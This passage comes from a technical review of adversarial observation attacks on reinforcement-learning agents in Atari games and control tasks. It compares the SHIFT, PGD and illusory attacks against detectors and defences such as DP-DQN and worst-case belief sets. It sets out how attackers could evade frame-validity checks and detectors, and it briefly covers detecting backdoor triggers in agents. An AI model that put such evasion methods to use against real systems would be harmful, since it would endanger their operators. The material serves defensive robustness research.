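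This comparison favours SHIFT, because SHIFT uses the same autoencoder and reduces this error while it generates a frame, whereas PGD doesn't try to reduce it. At the smallest budget, 1/255, PGD, MinBest and PA-AD all gave errors of about 3.5, although their frames differ from true ones by at most one level per pixel. True frames probably have errors of about the same size, so SHIFT's much lower error shows that the autoencoder can rebuild its frames accurately, but not that the game could have drawn them.

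Other measures, which SHIFT doesn't optimise, do suggest that SHIFT-O stays close to the true frame. On SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, SHIFT-O reached 0.9990, compared with 0.9972 for PGD at 1/255 and 0.7461 at 15/255. But a frame can closely resemble a valid one and still break a rule of the game. Adding a second ball of four pixels to a Pong frame moves it only about 300 levels in straight-line distance, while MinBest at 15/255 moves it 1,260. A distance threshold could therefore reject MinBest's noise but accept a frame with two balls.

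Because SHIFT generates the whole frame from noise, some pixels of the white bar in Pong will probably differ from the correct value of 236. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the generated frames may not be strictly valid. A defender who checked constant elements for their exact pixel values might therefore detect SHIFT in its present form, however realistic its frames look.

An attacker who knew about the check could get around it by copying the bar and the rest of the fixed scenery from the true frame and changing only the ball. They could also do without the diffusion model, because Sun and colleagues allow the attacker an unattacked copy of the game. The attacker could run this copy from a different starting point, send it the agent's actions, and show the agent only the copy's screen. The agent's actions would then control both games, but it would see only the copy. Every frame would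 be strictly valid and would respond correctly to the agent's actions, but would contain no information about the real ball.

Against this attacker, no defence that relies on the frames alone can do better than an agent that ignores them. The third view is therefore right that validity doesn't make a frame trustworthy. But an attack that defeats every defence can't show which one is better. To compare defences, the attacker must be limited, for example to staying close to the true frames or attacking only some of them. The diffusion defences stood out from the others when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the frames.

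### Natural images that fool classifiers

Research on image classifiers also finds that an image can fool a classifier without looking unnatural. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) showed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the set of natural images, but that others exist within it. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered every picture from a 3D scene, so they could be sure that their examples stayed within the training distribution. They trained networks on half a million of these pictures, then searched for small changes of viewpoint or lighting, within the range used in training, that caused mistakes. They found such a change of viewpoint in 71 per cent of cases, averaging 1.83 per cent, and such a change of lighting in 42 per cent, averaging 6.52 per cent.

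Restricting the attacker to valid images can still make attacks much weaker. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. They generated each image from a small set of numbers, so they could compute the right answer for any curve. The network was 98.75 per cent accurate on new images. A pixel-wise attack reduced this to 12.86 per cent, but an attack that could change only the numbers that generate the curve never reduced it below 94.8 per cent. The remaining mistakes were mostly on curves that people also find difficult.

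The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Kindermans and Staats used 66 million pictures, while Madan and colleagues' networks saw far fewer and were at most 82 per cent accurate before any attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* found that a network that does better on new images also resists natural-looking attacks better. But the amount of data needed can grow quickly with the number of dimensions. In a simple test with points instead of pictures, Madan and colleagues needed almost 100 times as many examples for 100 dimensions as for 20. Adding 20,000 of the harmful points to the training data made no difference.

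These results concern networks that misread a correct picture. SHIFT can also succeed by showing the agent a false picture, even if the agent reads it correctly. For example, a perfect Freeway player who sees an extra car will wait for it. Better training on valid frames could prevent the agent from misreading them, but it can't help the agent tell that the car isn't there.

SHIFT's scores may reflect both kinds of failure. The attack uses the agent's own network to adjust its frames, so besides a false car it may add faint changes that exploit the network's weaknesses. *NatADiff* (2025), which generates natural-looking images to fool classifiers, takes extra steps to weaken such pixel-wise perturbations. Sun and colleagues report how often the agent's action changes, which doesn't separate the two cases. To separate them, one could start the game from the valid frame closest to each false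 one and check whether the agent's action would be good there.

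## Can an agent recognise an invalid frame?

The second view depends on the agent being able to tell invalid frames from valid ones, at least roughly. The third view casts doubt on this, because an invalid frame can still pass every check the agent runs. For example, a Pong frame with a score of 21–21 is invalid because the game ends when one side reaches 21, but every object in it looks normal. A frame that shows the ball where no sequence of moves could put it is also invalid but looks normal. Whether an agent can recognise an invalid frame therefore depends on which of the game's rules it checks.

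### An alarm on Pong's white bar

The simplest exact check uses a constant element. The agent stores the positions of the pixels in Pong's white bar and raises an alarm if

max over i in the bar of |s̃ᵢ − 236| > 0

If the bar fills one row, this check takes 84 comparisons per frame and needs no training or threshold. On an emulator it never flags a true frame, because the game always draws the bar the same way and the conversion to a small grey image is deterministic. It flags any frame in which even one bar pixel has changed by one grey level.

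However, an attack may leave the bar unchanged. Tekgul and colleagues show perturbations from a single-step gradient attack with patches of unchanged pixels, where the agent's sensitivity was zero. If the bar lay inside such a patch, the alarm would miss the attack, so a defender should check all the fixed scenery.

A fuller check would redraw the whole Pong frame from its six numbers and compare all 7,056 pixels. This would detect any pixel-wise change of at least one grey level. A frame that passed would follow the game's drawing rules, but it could still show a situation that can't arise in play or that differs from the true one.

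### Noise, compression and cameras

The exact check relies on the emulator delivering every pixel unchanged. Suppose instead that a sensor adds random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation of about 2 grey levels. Each bar pixel would then read exactly 236 only about a fifth of the time. The chance that all 84 do so is about one in 10^59, so the check would flag every frame.

The defender could allow some deviation. At 15 frames per second, limiting false alarms to about one per hour requires a tolerance of roughly 10 levels per pixel. An attack at 15/255 would still set off the alarm, but about 99 per cent of frames attacked at 3/255 would pass.

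A defender does better to look at all the bar's pixels together. Noise of 2 levels gives an average squared deviation of 4. An attack that moves each bar pixel up or down by 3 levels raises this to 13, which is obvious from a single frame. An attack of 1 level (1/255) raises it only to 5, and the defender needs about 25 frames, or less than two seconds of play, to be sure it has risen. But sensor noise that grew from 2 to 2.24 levels would also raise it to 5 without any attack.

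Compression and cameras cause errors that are harder to model. JPEG stores a picture in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block, so the level of a bar pixel would change slightly whenever the ball entered its block. If a camera filmed the screen, the bar's level would depend on the lighting. If the recorded levels are proportional to the light, dimming the light by 5 per cent lowers the bar from 236 to 224, nearly as large a change as in an attack at 15/255. Outside an emulator, the defender therefore has to estimate what is normal and choose a threshold, as with a learned detector.

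### Comparing the frame with a prediction

Researchers began building learned detectors for Atari agents soon after the first attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame from the previous frames and the agent's actions. The detector runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the received one, and reports an attack if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold.

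Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.8, "stay" 0.1 and "down" 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the received one. The absolute differences add up to 1.4 out of a possible 2, which suggests an attack. If the attack changes the picture but not the agent's choice, the sum stays small and the detector doesn't flag the frame. Visual foresight therefore tests whether a frame is harmful, regardless of whether it is valid.

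Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game, collected from agents that chose a random action 30 per cent of the time. They tested it on Pong, Freeway and three other games, using three attacks with a budget of 0.003, about three quarters of a grey level. The attacker altered half of the frames, and an attack counted only if it changed the agent's action. They measured precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector caught. Visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time, including an autoencoder trained on the same amount of data. In Pong, detection improved as the frame predictions improved.

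Visual foresight did less well in a later test by Tekgul and colleagues, who rebuilt it and ran it against attacks with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels. In Pong, the agent still scored a perfect 21 under the single-step gradient attack. It scored only 0.7 and 0.4 under their two fixed perturbations, which were computed before the game, and −21 under a third fixed perturbation. The score of 0.7 is far below 21, although they write that visual foresight can recover the agent's score under that perturbation. In Freeway, the agent scored 22.9, 25.8 and 20.9 under the three fixed perturbations, compared with 32.0 without an attack.

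Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they said that defending against an attacker who did was an open problem. They also expected frame prediction to be difficult outside games and controlled settings, because the real world varies so much in appearance.

### Rebuilding the observation

An autoencoder trained only on normal data reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error can flag them. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, applied this idea with an autoencoder that also uses earlier observations. Their detector raises an alarm if any single value in an observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second autoencoder, trained on attacked copies of recorded data, then estimates the true observation. The agent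 uses this estimate only after an alarm, so the defence rarely interferes with normal operation.

They tested the defence on five simulated robots, whose observations are lists of 11 to 376 numbers rather than images. Without an attack, the least accurate detector was right 95 per cent of the time. Under attack, most detectors missed fewer than 4 per cent of the altered observations. The weakest results came from a hopping robot. One of its detectors missed almost no attacks, but its F1 score of 0.82, which combines precision and recall, suggests that about three in ten of its alarms were false. In one test, a humanoid robot under attack earned 431 points without the defence and 4,849 with it, compared with 5,438 when there was no attack.

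Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both autoencoders. In the worst case, the defended robot earned 28 per cent less reward than it had under the ordinary attack. In several other tests it earned more, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of misleading the detector and the policy at the same time.

An autoencoder that cleans up the observation but raises no alarm has had mixed results since. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tried one in a driving simulator that gives the agent 25 numbers instead of a picture. Under a single-step gradient attack, it raised the average reward on a motorway only from 5.87 to 6.94, while an unattacked agent earned 30.63. When cars had to merge, it raised the reward from 2.90 to 7.83, while an unattacked agent earned 11.93. Averaging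 its output with those of two other simple filters raised the reward to 18.38 on the motorway and 11.49 when merging.

These results may not carry over to Atari. A robot's observation has no white bar, and a small change to a joint angle can produce another possible reading. For a Pong frame, the difficulty is precision. An autoencoder can reliably reveal a one-level change only if it rebuilds every pixel to within one grey level.

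### Watching the actions instead of the image

Tekgul and colleagues proposed AD³, a detector that records how often each action follows another, without using the frame. An attack that keeps changing the agent's moves disturbs this pattern.

The agent first plays 12 games without an attack, from which the detector learns the normal pattern, and then 24 more to set the threshold. During a game, the detector compares the current pattern with the normal one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

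D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the current probability of an action following the previous one, and q is its normal probability. Suppose "up" normally follows "up" 90 per cent of the time. If this share falls to 85 per cent, the divergence is about 0.01, but if it falls to 50 per cent, it is about 0.51. The detector raises an alarm if the divergence stays too high for long enough.

In Pong, AD³ had perfect precision and recall against all five attacks tested, for three agents trained with different algorithms. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, and recall was 0.5 to 0.8 in the other three. AD³ missed attacks that changed few of the agent's actions. In Breakout, an attacked game can end after as few as 112 steps, which may not be enough for AD³ to learn the agent's current pattern of actions. Its precision for the DQN agent in that game was 0.7 against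 four attacks and 0.2 against the fifth.

AD³ is also slow. In Pong it skips the first 400 steps, nearly half a minute at 15 decisions per second, because the pattern is still unstable. It can detect interference with a game but can't identify which frames are false. Tekgul and colleagues designed it for attacks that last the whole game.

### Detectors against newer attacks

Sun and colleagues tested detection again in 2025, using two standard alarms on attacked games of Freeway. Both use the Wasserstein distance between successive frames, their measure of history alignment. The first alarm sounds if three distances in a row exceed a limit based on unattacked games. The second, called CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations:

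Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1.5), with an alarm when Cₜ > 3

Here xₜ is the deviation from normal at step t. A steady deviation of 2.5 adds 1 to the total at each step and sets off the alarm at the fourth. A single larger deviation may not set it off if the following steps are normal.

The two alarms gave the same result for every attack. The table also shows the average distance between frames, in thousandths, and the average error of an autoencoder trained on clean frames.

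| Attack in Freeway | Both alarms | Distance between frames | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | missed | 0.81 | 3.45 |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | missed | 0.82 | 3.47 |
| MinBest, 1/255 | detected | 0.88 | 3.45 |
| PGD, 15/255 | detected | 1.63 | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | detected | 1.34 | 6.06 |
| MinBest, 15/255 | detected | 1.75 | 5.35 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | missed | 0.80 | 6.41 |
| Shift by one pixel | missed | 0.80 | 9.32 |
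| SHIFT-O | missed | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | missed | 0.84 | 1.05 |

The alarms detected every attack at 15/255, but at 1/255 they detected only MinBest. The average distance doesn't explain this, since SHIFT-O has a slightly higher average than MinBest at 1/255 but went undetected. Sun and colleagues report only whether each alarm detected an attack, not how quickly it did so or how often it sounded in normal play.

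An alarm based on the autoencoder, with a threshold of 4, would flag the average frame from the rotation, the shift and all the attacks at 15/255, but not the average frame from the other five attacks. So even the three alarms together would probably miss PGD and PA-AD at 1/255 and both versions of SHIFT.

Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a detector of images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The difference is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones. DIRE flagged 97.6 per cent of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95.5 per cent in Freeway, but only 3 to 5 per cent of SHIFT frames. They don't say how many true frames it flagged, so it may have flagged SHIFT frames no more often than true ones.

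Other recent attacks also get past detectors. He et al. tested two general detectors of adversarial images on 1,000 attacked observations from each attack method, and report that their own attack can effectively evade both.

### Unusual frames and invalid frames

None of these detectors measures validity. Visual foresight measures how unexpected the agent's response is, the autoencoder measures how hard an observation is to reconstruct, and the distance alarms measure sudden change. DIRE tests for signs that a diffusion model made the image, but such a model could in principle produce a valid frame.

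The difference is clearest for PGD at 1/255. The attacked frame's distance from the previous frame is hard to distinguish from that in ordinary play, but a bar pixel at 235 would prove the frame invalid. An exact check of Freeway's fixed scenery would very probably have caught both small-budget attacks that the distance alarms missed. It would probably also have caught the rotation and the shift, which move the scenery, and perhaps SHIFT.

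None of these studies ran such a check, and there may be no published test of one against these attacks. Sun and colleagues consider strict validity intractable when data are limited, and treat realistic frames as "indistinguishable from valid states". They are right that an agent usually can't prove a frame valid, but one broken rule is enough to prove it invalid, and an emulator makes some rules easy to check. It is therefore unknown how well SHIFT evades detection in a game with exact pixels.

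*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a newer detector that shows why researchers nevertheless prefer to measure unusualness. It looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave when, for example, a certain pattern of pixels appears. The detector fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the agent's observations and actions in normal play, and uses the model's uncertainty about a new step as the alarm signal. The defender therefore needs no list of the game's rules and no access to the agent's network. For triggers made of pixels, a random triggered step gets a higher uncertainty score than a random normal one about 86 per cent of the time, on average. Guo and Huang haven't shown that the method works against pixel-wise noise.

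They also prove that the uncertainty about a normal step approaches zero as recorded play increases. The proof assumes that the step comes from the same distribution as the recordings, so a normal step from a different distribution can cause a false alarm.

### False alarms on rare valid frames

A detector trained on a good player's games has the same gaps as a purifier trained on them, and may mistake valid frames missing from those games for attacks. If an attack leads the agent into a situation that those games don't cover, the detector may keep raising alarms after the attack has stopped and the agent is receiving true frames again.

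Sudden changes can be valid too. In Freeway, the chicken jumps back to its starting side after each crossing, and in Pong the ball returns to the middle after each point. Requiring three unusual distances in a row prevents an alarm after a single jump.

Exact checks can also raise false alarms if the defender learns the constants from too narrow a range of play. If an agent wins every recorded game 21–0, its opponent's score always reads 0. A program that looks for unchanging pixels would treat that zero as constant, and the check would flag a valid frame when the agent first conceded a point. The defender can avoid this by taking the constants from the game's code or by also recording bad players.

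Even a low rate of false alarms matters when an agent acts many times per second. The lowest accuracy that Xiong and colleagues found on normal observations was 95 per cent. At that accuracy, an agent making 15 decisions per second would get about 45 false alarms per minute. If an attacker altered one frame in a thousand and the detector caught every altered frame, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

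Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every nine minutes if they occurred independently. But a rare situation usually lasts for several frames, so false alarms tend to come in groups. Waiting for the third alarm also gives an attacker two frames before the agent reacts.

### What the agent should do after an alarm

After an alarm marks a frame as suspicious, the agent still has to choose an action. Lin and colleagues (2017) let it act on the predicted frame instead of the suspicious one. In their tests, the agent kept playing well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames, whereas choosing random actions after an alarm did not work well. Using the predicted frame can hurt performance if the alarm is false or the prediction is poor. In Tekgul and colleagues' test of visual foresight, the agent scored 32 in Freeway without an attack, two points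 less than an undefended agent.

Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game. With AD³, their Pong agent lost none of its attacked games at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, because they didn't count a suspended game as a loss. Suspension makes sense if the agent can stop safely, but a car in traffic may not be able to. It also helps an attacker who only wants to interrupt the agent. With the exact alarm on Pong's bar, changing one pixel by one level would stop the game.

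The agent could also switch to an action that doesn't depend on the frame. This would work fairly well in Freeway, where it could always move forward, but not in Pong.

An agent could also use an ordinary DQN until the exact alarm sounded, and switch to DP-DQN only then. It would lose no reward in games without an attack, and the purifier would slow it only during an attack. But the ordinary DQN would have no defence against attacks that the alarm missed. The lack of an alarm is therefore a poor reason to switch off the other defences, unless the check covers every change that the attacker could make.

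## What does the protecting: valid frames, history or the worst-case rule?

DP-DQN, the defence that kept its score in Pong at 15/255, purifies each frame into four candidates, then picks an action based on the worst of them. Its scores don't show which of these two steps protects the agent. An agent could also draw on what it saw and did earlier in the game, which DP-DQN's purifier doesn't use.

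### The worst-case rule

Let M be the belief set, the true frames or states that the agent still considers possible. The worst-case rule is

π(s̃) = the action a with the highest value of min over m in M of Q(m, a)

For each action, the agent finds the lowest value across the candidates, and then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose a Pong agent has three candidate frames and two actions:

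| | Up | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Lowest value | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average value | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Under the worst-case rule the agent stays, while an agent that averaged over the candidates would move up. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, reject averaging because it dilutes the bad candidate with harmless ones, and the attacker is free to pick the bad one. (Sun and Zheng also wrote the 2024 paper on DP-DQN.)

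Staying is worth at least 0.60 if the true frame is among the three candidates and the Q-values are accurate. If the true frame is missing, the rule guarantees no minimum value. With only one candidate, the agent takes the best action for that frame, as an ordinary DQN would.

The simplest belief set is the whole ε-ball around the received frame. It always contains the true frame, but it also contains images up to 2ε away from the true frame, and the agent has to guard against all of them. For a simplified version of their method, Sun and Zheng prove that this caution, together with the attack, eventually costs the agent at most

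(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · 2εγ · ( l_r + l_p · |S| · R_max/(1 − γ) )

Here l_r and l_p limit how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to a nearby one, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest reward for one step. The loss grows at most in proportion to the budget. But with γ = 0.99 the first factor alone is 19,900, and |S| is very large for images, so the bound has no practical use for Atari.

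### Updating the belief set

History can make the belief set smaller. After each action, the agent works out every state that it could have reached from the old set, and keeps those within ε of the new observation:

M_{t+1} = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a_t) > 0 for some s in M_t } ∩ B_ε(s̃_{t+1})

On an example 5 × 5 grid, every move takes the agent exactly one cell. The attacker may report the agent's true cell or any cell directly beside, above or below it. The agent starts at column 2, row 2, written (2,2), and moves right, then up.

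| | True cell | Reported cell | Cells reachable from the old set | New belief set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2) | (3,2) | | (3,2), (2,2), (4,2), (3,1), (3,3) |
| After moving right | (3,2) | (3,3) | (4,2), (3,2), (5,2), (4,1), (4,3) | (3,2), (4,3) |
| After moving up | (3,3) | (2,3) | (3,3), (4,4) | (3,3) |

All three reports were false, yet after two moves the agent knows where it is. A cleverer attacker would have made (4,3) the final report. That cell is next to both (3,3) and (4,4), so both would have stayed in the set. The two candidates move in parallel, so the attacker can prevent the agent from telling which is correct until one runs into a wall.

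Accurate reports narrow the set of possible positions even less. If the attacker always reports the true cell, the set consists of that cell and its four neighbours. Away from the walls, all five shift with the agent and fit the next report, so an unattacked agent never becomes sure of its position.

The true state stays in the set as long as the attacker keeps to the budget and the agent knows how the game works. A single report beyond the budget can remove the true state, and it may then never return, because each new set contains only states that follow from the old one.

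### Removing one part at a time

Sun and Zheng built a separate defence, BP-DQN, for their two-coordinate GridWorld. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, reads the past observations and actions and proposes 30 candidates for the true position. The agent applies the worst-case rule to these candidates. It earns 200 points for reaching the gold and loses 50 for reaching the bomb and 1 for every step. The game stops after 100 steps. The table gives each agent's lowest score under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD.

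| GridWorld | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 156.5 | −10.7 | −53 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −97.5 | −100 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 147 | 114 |

The defences that train the agent to keep its action steady did worse than no defence, even when nobody attacked. In this game, a small change in the observation can mean that the agent really is somewhere else and should act differently, so an agent that acts the same way at every nearby position can't find its way around a wall.

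To see which part of their defences mattered, Sun and Zheng removed one at a time.

| | Worst-case rule alone | Candidates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| GridWorld, PGD at 0.5 | −71 | 45.7 | 176 |

In Pong, the purifier provides nearly all the protection. Adding the worst-case rule raises the score by half a point, which is less than the standard deviation of either score over ten games. In the GridWorld, neither the purifier nor the rule is enough alone, but together they do very well.

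The tests don't separate the three factors as fully as the column headings suggest. For "rule alone", the agent kept its trained network but drew its candidates at random from the ε-ball around the received observation. In Pong, such candidates are useless. Suppose the attack moves every pixel by the full 15 levels in the most harmful direction. Each candidate then changes every pixel again by a random amount. In a network that simply adds up its pixels with equal weights, these random changes typically cancel less than 1 per cent of the attack's effect. Every candidate therefore keeps almost all of that effect, and the lowest value among them reveals little about the true frame. The score of −21 shows that the rule needs good candidates, but the rule might still help if it had them.

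In the GridWorld, the ball has only two dimensions, so random candidates cover it well, and the problem is more likely excessive caution. A score of −100 means the agent wandered until time ran out. An average of −71 with a standard deviation of 91 would fit nine such games and one in which the agent quickly found the gold.

For "candidates alone", Sun and Zheng used a single candidate and also switched to an ordinary DQN, which had never trained on purified frames or estimated positions. The gain from 45.7 to 176 may therefore come partly from training on these inputs.

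### Why the two games differ

A perturbed Pong frame still shows the ball in the right place, so it contains nearly everything a purifier needs. After purification, little uncertainty remains for the worst-case rule to handle.

Sun and Zheng say that perturbed positions in the GridWorld look so much like true ones that a diffusion model would struggle to learn which way to correct them. The agent can detect a false position only from its earlier observations and moves. These often leave several possible true positions, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing among them.

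Sun and Zheng expect a defender in Atari to need both purification and history only against an attacker who changes a frame's meaning as well as its pixels. A year later, Sun and others published SHIFT, an attack that changes both.

### Is it the training or the acting?

BP-DQN and DP-DQN use the worst-case rule in two places. The agent follows it when choosing an action, and training also uses it to compute the value that the Q-function should learn:

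y = r + γ · max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m, a′)

If the protection came from training, the agent could drop the worst-case rule when it plays and save computation. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this by training some agents with this target and others with the ordinary target. During training, both kinds faced attacks and followed the worst-case rule. Each then played with the worst-case rule and, separately, with the ordinary rule, which takes the best action for whatever the agent observes.

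Their main test used a 5 × 5 grid where the attacker could report the true cell or a neighbouring one. The agent lost 1 point per step, earned 10 for the gold and lost 10 for the bomb, and games stopped after 1,000 steps. They trained 21 attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief set, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The last column gives each agent's lowest score across the 21 attackers and unattacked play, averaged over the repetitions.

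| Training | Rule when playing | No attack | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacked | Ordinary | 7.35 | −969 |
| Attacked, ordinary target | Ordinary | 7.45 | −950 |
| Attacked, ordinary target | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Attacked, worst-case target | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Attacked, worst-case target | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection comes from using the worst-case rule while playing. The rule gave a better lowest score in 89.6 per cent of repetitions for agents trained with the worst-case target, and in 76.4 per cent for agents trained with the ordinary target. When both groups played with the rule, the agents trained with the worst-case target did better in 65.4 per cent of repetitions. Training under attack with the ordinary target was barely better than training without attacks.

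But the rule was far too cautious. An agent that followed it in both training and play scored −687 when nobody attacked, and 70 per cent of its unattacked games ran to the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 repetitions, it did worse unattacked than against any of the attackers. The same agent had a median score of 7.09 when it played unattacked with the ordinary rule, so it had usually learned the way to the gold.

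The size of the belief set explains this. The set averaged 3.64 cells without an attack and 2.53 under attack, as expected if honest reports narrow it less than false ones. With three or four candidate cells on such a small map, one is often next to the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell budget is too large for a 5 × 5 grid, though they haven't tried a larger grid. They suggest using the worst-case rule only when the belief set is large or the best two actions are nearly equal.

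The rule is also weaker against an attacker who can see the belief set. The agent with worst-case training and play averaged −159 against three attackers that were trained on that kind of agent but could not see the belief set, and −435 against three that could.

### The rule needs a good belief set

In the same study, Venkatesh and colleagues used a continuous version of the grid, with moves of 0.5 and a budget of 0.25, to compare two belief sets for the worst-case rule. One was the whole ε-ball, and the other was a smaller box that they updated from the history. They calculated the box from the exact rules of movement, so it always contained the true position. Each agent trained with the same set it used in play.

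| Continuous grid | No attack | Search attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 4.1 | −20.8 | −18.1 |
| Worst-case rule, whole ε-ball | −0.6 | −26.0 | −28.2 |
| Worst-case rule, box from history | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Without history, the worst-case rule made the agent perform worse than an undefended one. The two together kept the score above zero under both attacks and lowered it only slightly when nobody attacked. This agrees with Sun and Zheng's GridWorld result, where the rule alone scored −71. On this grid, Venkatesh and colleagues found no measurable benefit from training with the worst-case target, but they compared only five trained agents of each kind.

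Their third test was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score at most 500. The test used ordinary DQNs with no further training and changed only how the DQNs chose actions. The score rose from 291 to 500 under random noise, and from 300 to 500 under an attack that searched for harmful observations. When they drew the candidates at random instead of using a guaranteed box, the scores were 287 under noise and 345 under the attack. The worst-case rule was the same, so the difference came from the candidates.

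Learning the belief set from data can also fail. In another CartPole test, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a recurrent network to produce the candidates. Without an attack, the resulting agent scored 132, compared with 499 for an ordinary DQN. Against a trained attacker, it scored 11, compared with the DQN's 113. Retraining the agent caused part of the drop, since the retrained agent scored only 334 without an attack even when it used the ordinary rule.

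The guaranteed box stops helping when the budget is too large. In a small test with two agents, raising the CartPole budget from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the worst score from 500 to about 140. The worst-case rule also made each decision take between 2.3 and 34 times as long, depending on the game and the number of candidates. This slowdown matters less for DP-DQN, which spends most of its time on purification.

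The study doesn't cover Atari, and its guaranteed boxes need an exact model of how the state changes. So it can't show whether the worst-case rule matters in DP-DQN. A direct test would keep DP-DQN's purifier and retrained network and change only the number of candidates, from four to one.

### What legal sequences add to legal frames

DMBP, the diffusion defence by Yang and Xu, uses the last few observations and actions in the purification itself. Sun and colleagues tested it with a history of four steps. DMBP works only while the agent is playing, so a defender can add it to an agent that is already trained.

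A sequence is legal if the game could produce its frames in that order, given the agent's actions. Requiring a legal sequence rules out more than checking each frame separately. For example, at 12/255 or more, an attacker can send a Pong frame that fits two paddle positions one row apart. Both positions are valid, but an agent that knows where its paddle was and which way it moved may be able to rule one out. If the ball vanishes from a single frame, the agent can estimate its position from earlier frames.

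An agent that starts from valid states and updates its belief set exactly needs no separate validity check, because every state the game can reach from a valid state is also valid. Sun and Zheng consider history-based estimates too computationally demanding for 84 × 84 frames, but an emulator makes them easier to compute. Atari 2600 games are deterministic, and test set-ups commonly begin each game after a random number of idle frames, up to 30. A defender could run 30 copies of the game, one from each possible start, and send the agent's actions to all of them. The defender would discard any copy whose frame differs from the received one by more than ε in some pixel, and the remaining copies would be the exact belief set. Some set-ups also repeat the previous action at random, which would make the copies branch. Outside an emulator, a defender rarely has such an exact model.

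DMBP has no such guarantee, because it learns from recorded play what usually comes next. Its history may also contain false frames, and a mistake in one reconstruction can carry over into the next. In Pong, it did better than DP-DQN against SHIFT-O but hardly any better against SHIFT-I, whose false frames follow from one another.

### When the whole sequence is false

Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022), in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, proposed attacks that replace the agent's observations with a false sequence that follows the game's rules. In a later version of the paper, they define a perfect illusory attack as one under which the observations and actions have exactly the same probability distribution as in an unattacked game, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is zero. They also train weaker attacks that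 keep the divergence below a chosen limit.

A perfect attack on CartPole is simple. The starting position is random and as likely to lean left as right, so the attacker first shows the agent the mirror image of the true start. After that, the attacker ignores the real cart and calculates each observation from the previous false one and the agent's action. The real pole falls because the agent is balancing the simulated one.

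Franzmeyer and colleagues tried this on four control tasks that don't use images. They gave the agent a learned detector, set to raise an alarm in about 3 per cent of normal games.

| | Score, no attack | Score, perfect attack | Alarms, no attack | Alarms, perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 30.1 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,205 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 5.9 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
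| Hopper | 958 | 679 | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The detector raised an alarm no more often under the illusory attack than in normal play, although it caught between 96 and 100 per cent of games under a strong conventional attack. If two kinds of game produce the same observations with the same probabilities, even a better detector can't tell them apart from the observations alone. The same is true of people. Ten students watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked as suspicious 34 per cent of the unattacked clips, 32 per cent of those under one of the weaker illusory attacks and 81 per cent of those under the conventional attack.

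The attack works only if the attacker can show the agent a false starting state. If a deterministic game has only one possible start, an agent with an exact copy of the game could predict every frame and would notice any other sequence. Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks don't scale to images, but an attacker could get around this by running a second copy of an Atari game and showing the agent that copy's screen.

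A budget limits what an attacker can do with a legal false sequence. If every false observation must stay within ε of the true one, an exact belief set contains both the true state and the false one. The agent can't use history to tell which is right, just as it couldn't separate the two cells on the grid when the attacker reported (4,3), but it can still use the worst-case rule to find an action that is acceptable in both. The perfect attacks in the table had no such tight limit, and the true state could be far from anything the agent saw.

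### An independent sensor or a trusted frame

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend giving the agent some information that the attacker can't change. Their example is a rescue robot whose camera is under attack but whose accelerometers still work. The agent can then remove from its belief set every state that doesn't fit the trusted readings.

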